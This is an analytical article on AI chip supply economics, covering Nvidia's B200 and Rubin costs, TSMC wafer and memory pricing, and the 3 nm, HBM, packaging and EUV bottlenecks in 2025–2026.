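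On these numbers, Nvidia raises its prices by more dollars than its costs rise, but not by enough to keep its percentage margin. If it treated higher wafer prices the same way, a 15% rise would add about $380, or 1.1%, to the price of a B200. This estimate is rough because the 15% applies to complete servers from other builders, who may have raised their own margins, and because Nvidia's mix of products will change. Strong demand might also have led Nvidia to raise its prices even if memory had stayed cheap. Kress called the memory shortage a symptom of the same surge in demand that is driving Nvidia's growth.

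### TSMC's price increases

TSMC has reportedly planned to raise its 3 nm prices in late 2026 and again in 2027. The increases would affect Rubin but not the B200, which uses the older 5 nm family. Even two successive rises of 15% would add only about $725 to the cost of each Rubin accelerator, assuming its logic dies cost twice the B200's $900 and one package in five fails. That is 1.3% of the $55,000 that Morgan Stanley expects buyers to pay.

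Higher memory prices could add far more. If HBM4 rose from about $17 per gigabyte to the $53 that Bernstein expects in 2027, each Rubin accelerator would cost about $13,000 more to make, including packaging losses. That is 24% of the same selling price.

Huang publicly supported higher TSMC prices as Nvidia's chief executive. His support is weak evidence about costs, because he had reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia's most important manufacturer, and competitors that use TSMC would face higher prices too. But his position makes financial sense. Nvidia earns about $28,600 of gross profit on a B200 sold at $35,000, so it could pay 15% more for wafers and still increase its total gross profit if that got it 0.6% more accelerators to sell.

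## Whether the supply of wafers limits AI compute

A wafer is worth far more to Nvidia than the $17,000 it pays. At a 60% die yield and an 80% packaging yield, one wafer makes about 15 B200s, which sell for $35,000 each, or about $525,000 in total. Nvidia's gross profit on them is about $430,000, or 25 times the price of the wafer.

A cheap input can still limit production if nothing can replace it. Every B200 needs two logic dies, and extra memory or packaging can't make up for a missing one. If TSMC delivers 10% fewer wafers than Nvidia needs, Nvidia makes 10% fewer B200s. Whether wafers are the limit depends on how many TSMC can make, how many its other customers take, and whether memory or packaging runs out first.

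### Who gains from a shortage

Nvidia could pay several times today's wafer price and still make a profit. The table assumes that a B200 still sells for $35,000 and that its other parts cost the same as before. The wafer share includes dies lost in packaging.

| Price of a wafer | Cost of making a B200 | Wafer share | Nvidia's gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | $6,400 | 18% | 82% |
| $85,000 | $10,900 | 52% | 69% |
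| $170,000 | about $16,500 | 68% | 53% |

Buyers might pay the same in all three cases. If Nvidia already charges as much as they will pay, a higher wafer price only moves profit from Nvidia to TSMC. The wafer's low share of the accelerator's cost therefore depends partly on how TSMC sets its prices, and it could rise a lot without any change in how the chips are made.

TSMC charges far less than that. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic". Customers now start working with TSMC at least two to three years before production, so it has reason to avoid sudden increases that might send their next designs to Samsung or Intel. It may be getting bolder, though, since suppliers quoted in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) said it had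 become more explicit about its bargaining power. But its reported price increases of around 15% are far smaller than those in the table.

For now, most of the gain goes to companies that can get wafers at TSMC's price. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says Nvidia committed to large orders much earlier than Google or Amazon. When Google later asked for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. Patel inferred some of this from data on wafer orders and data centers, so the details are uncertain.

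Owners of older accelerators gain too. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy and run over five years, and says some AI labs have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two or three years. He thinks the H100's rental price would fall towards $0.70 an hour if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest accelerators. These H100s are already built, so a change in wafer costs can't explain the difference.

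### Packaging and memory in 2025

Logic wafers probably weren't the main limit on AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers (the 3 nm and 5 nm families). Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than these AI chips combined.

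Epoch AI earlier estimated the shares at over 90% for both HBM and CoWoS, and about 12% for logic. The logic estimates differ mostly because the earlier version put total supply at 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers, while the quarterly figures in the later one add up to about 3.8 million. Both imply that the four designers used roughly 400,000 wafers.

These shares show how much AI chips could grow by taking supply from other products. AI designers used a tenth of advanced wafers, so TSMC could have doubled their supply by moving another tenth over from phones and PCs. But they already used 90% of HBM, so to get much more they had to wait for memory makers to expand. The argument isn't conclusive, since TSMC had promised many of the other wafers to other customers, but it fits TSMC's repeated statements that CoWoS was sold out.

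The tightest point also moved during 2025, from CoWoS to HBM. The four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the start of the year, but their share fell to 83–86% from the second quarter as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The 97% figure depends heavily on when Nvidia bought the memory in its year-end inventory, and Epoch had to guess that timing.

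### The 3 nm shortage in 2026

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, March 2026) names TSMC's 3 nm wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI compute in 2026, if not the biggest. Google, Amazon and AMD are using the same 3 nm family as Nvidia's Rubin for their own accelerators. The article estimates that AI will take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

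Epoch's 10% and SemiAnalysis's 60% a year later aren't directly comparable. Epoch divided by all 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, while SemiAnalysis divided by 3 nm wafers alone. Epoch also counted only accelerators, while SemiAnalysis included the processors and networking chips that go with them. Nvidia's main accelerators in 2025, the Blackwell chips, use the 5 nm family, so a count of 3 nm wafers would leave them out.

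A rough calculation makes the 2026 figure comparable with Epoch's by expressing it as a share of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers combined. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) gives TSMC's 3 nm capacity as 160,000–175,000 wafers a month, or about 2 million a year. AI's 60% would be about 1.2 million. If 5 nm output stayed at the 2.4 million wafers that Epoch estimates for 2025, AI's 3 nm wafers would be about 27% of the combined total. Including the Blackwell dies that TSMC still makes on 5 nm would raise that share. So AI's share has probably risen a lot, though part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of chips.

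AI has less room to grow than you might think from the 27% figure, because TSMC can't make a chip designed for 3 nm on a 5 nm production line. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment, but Rubin mostly has to compete with other AI chips, phones and PCs for 3 nm wafers.

Phones are the most likely source of extra wafers, because expensive memory is raising phone prices and hurting sales. Chiam and colleagues expect phone chips to use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026, and estimate that a quarter of these would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators. Those accelerators would also need HBM. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and ordinary memory has become about as profitable as HBM. Memory makers therefore have little reason to switch production to HBM unless accelerator companies pay more. Freeing logic wafers could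 make memory the limit again.

The evidence on packaging is mixed. Chiam and colleagues say CoWoS is easing, partly because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the 3 nm wafers it expects to have, and partly because other companies can do some of the packaging. But on its July call, TSMC still described packaging capacity as short, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported the same in September.

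C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, has passed on a similar view from the companies that buy accelerators. When an analyst asked him in January 2026 whether a lack of electricity might hold back data centers, Wei replied that cloud companies had planned their power supply years earlier and had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". This is useful evidence because it comes from the buyers, but they also want TSMC to build more factories. "Silicon from TSMC" could also include packaging. By June, Wei was saying, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

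### The wafers in a gigawatt data center

AI companies often measure data centers by the electricity they use. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 3 nm wafers, 6,000 5 nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, and that the whole gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion. At Epoch's central estimate of $20,000 each, the 3 nm wafers cost $1.1 billion, about 2% of the total.

If TSMC doubled its 3 nm price and everyone else's prices stayed the same, the data center would cost about 2% more. But if TSMC delivered 10% fewer wafers, a shortfall worth only $110 million, the company building the data center would be short a tenth of its computing systems.

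The wafer count is surprisingly high. Nvidia's figures of 1.5 million accelerators for a 4.25-gigawatt site imply about 350,000 Rubins per gigawatt, or only 6.4 Rubins per 3 nm wafer. Rubin has two large logic dies, like the B200, so at the B200's yields each wafer would produce about 15. With an 80% packaging yield, a figure of 6.4 would mean that only a quarter of the dies work, which seems too low for a chip that Nvidia is selling in large numbers.

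Patel probably included other chips in his count. He doesn't say so, but he expects most of Nvidia's processors, switches and networking chips to be on 3 nm by the end of 2026. At 15 Rubins per wafer, though, the accelerators would need only about 23,500 wafers, leaving 31,500 for everything else. That is a lot for supporting chips, so he may also have assumed lower yields.

The estimate for phone wafers has the same ratio, at 700,000 Rubins from about 109,000 wafers. It also comes from SemiAnalysis and may use the same assumptions, so it doesn't settle how many wafers a gigawatt needs. But this uncertainty makes little difference to the cost. If a gigawatt needed only 23,500 wafers, they would cost $470 million, or about 1% of the total. Even with Patel's higher count, Nvidia's expected revenue of $40 billion per gigawatt is more than $700,000 for each 3 nm wafer.

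### Why TSMC can't quickly make more

Paying more for wafers wouldn't produce many more of them in the short run. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC's 3 nm factories to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, with some production steps moved to other factories to free up space. To raise output much further, TSMC needs more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where it makes chips. It must build these before installing equipment, and Wei says a new factory takes two to three years.

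Factories that would have added chip supply in 2026 needed funding a few years ago. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies began spending heavily on AI. It calls TSMC the brake on AI expansion and argues that this caution is rational, because an empty factory could be a disaster for TSMC, but that it hurts cloud companies by leaving them with too few chips.

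The low price of wafers probably makes this worse. An extra wafer brings TSMC less than $20,000 of revenue and Nvidia more than $500,000, so Nvidia loses much more from a shortage than TSMC does. TSMC would have a stronger reason to build spare capacity if customers paid more per wafer or agreed to cover the cost of factories that turned out to be unnecessary. Stratechery argues that TSMC's customers should instead help Samsung or Intel become serious competitors.

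TSMC is now expanding quickly. It plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. According to the transcript of its October call that 张 published in *台积电法说会*, TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process after reaching its target, but is making an exception for 3 nm. It expects to start 3 nm production at new factories in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027; in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027; and in Japan and at a second new Tainan factory in 2028.

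Even so, TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). TSMC said this while Asian chip shares were falling over doubts about AI spending, so it had a reason to sound confident about demand. Its own spending is stronger evidence of demand, because it will lose a lot of money if the demand doesn't appear.

Reports from December suggest that wafers are still in short supply but aren't the only problem. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, needs more wafers from TSMC. Broadcom is also having trouble getting optical components and circuit boards, and advanced packaging is another constraint.

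*'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Wei blames the wafer shortage on a lack of chipmaking equipment. The most important machines are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools that print the finest patterns on a chip, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Patel calculates that making the chips for one gigawatt of Rubin systems a year takes about three and a half of these tools, which together cost around $1.2 billion and last for many years. ASML can make about 70 a year and may reach a little over 100 by 2030. Patel expects EUV tools to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029.
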